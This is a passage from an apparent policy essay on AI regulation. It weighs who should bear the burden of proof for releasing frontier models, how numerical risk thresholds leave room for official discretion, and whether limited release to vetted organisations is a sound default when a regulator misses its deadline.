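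However, none of their principles determines a burden of proof. An agency can follow its own rules, give honest reasons and apply nothing retroactively whether it blocks every model not proved safe or releases every model not proved dangerous. The two sides also cannot simply extend the truce to burdens and defaults, because the reasons for preferring one burden or default to another are mostly estimates of *p*, *C* and *H*, on which they disagree.

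### Choosing the burden in public

Defenders of neutrality can reply that legislators should choose the burden of proof openly. Congress could let a regulator block any model with more than a 1-in-500 chance of killing over 50 people, give it 60 days to decide, and specify what happens if it misses the deadline. Members who thought the threshold too cautious could vote against it. All of these choices would be consistent with the rule of law.

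This reply keeps the thin conception of the rule of law neutral about the content of laws. Someone who adds a presumption of liberty to that conception could still say that any approval rule violates the rule of law, but would have to say the same of the American system for approving new drugs.

Accepting this reply also means accepting that people cannot settle the whole procedure first and argue about strictness later, because a vote on the burden of proof is also a vote on how much risk to accept. But both sides can still agree that the statute should state the burden and that officials should apply it as stated. Legislators can also want to know which threshold officials used, whatever threshold they prefer themselves. After the June export directive, members of both parties asked the Commerce Department which "standards, criteria, and evidentiary thresholds" it had used, in a letter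 released by the Office of Rep. Liccardo.

A numerical risk limit would not remove official discretion. Nobody can yet measure a 1-in-500 chance of disaster, so under a limit set at that level, a regulator could estimate 1 in 400 to block a model or 1 in 600 to allow its release. Requiring the regulator to publish its estimates would help, because outsiders could compare them across models and over several years.

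Legislators can also look for defaults that suit people who disagree about how likely a model is to be dangerous. Suppose that when the deadline passes, the developer may supply the model only to vetted organisations until the regulator decides. Say this costs $80 million if the model is safe, and cuts the harm from a dangerous model to $5 billion. With the earlier figures for full release and blocking, limited release has the lowest expected cost whenever *p* is between about 0.08 and 2.3 percent. A legislator who puts the danger at 0.1 percent and one who puts it at 2 percent should therefore both prefer this default. The government and the companies improvised similar arrangements for Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 in June.

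A power to correct mistakes would also make a release rule easier to accept. Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency halting orders almost as soon as it passed. If officials can withdraw a model a week after a missed deadline, releasing a dangerous one should usually do less harm. Published weights are an exception, and a legislature might reasonably set a stricter default for them.

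Both compromises work only when legislators disagree moderately about the danger and roughly agree on the costs. A legislator who puts the danger at one in a million will want full release after a missed deadline, while one who puts it at one in ten will want the model held back.
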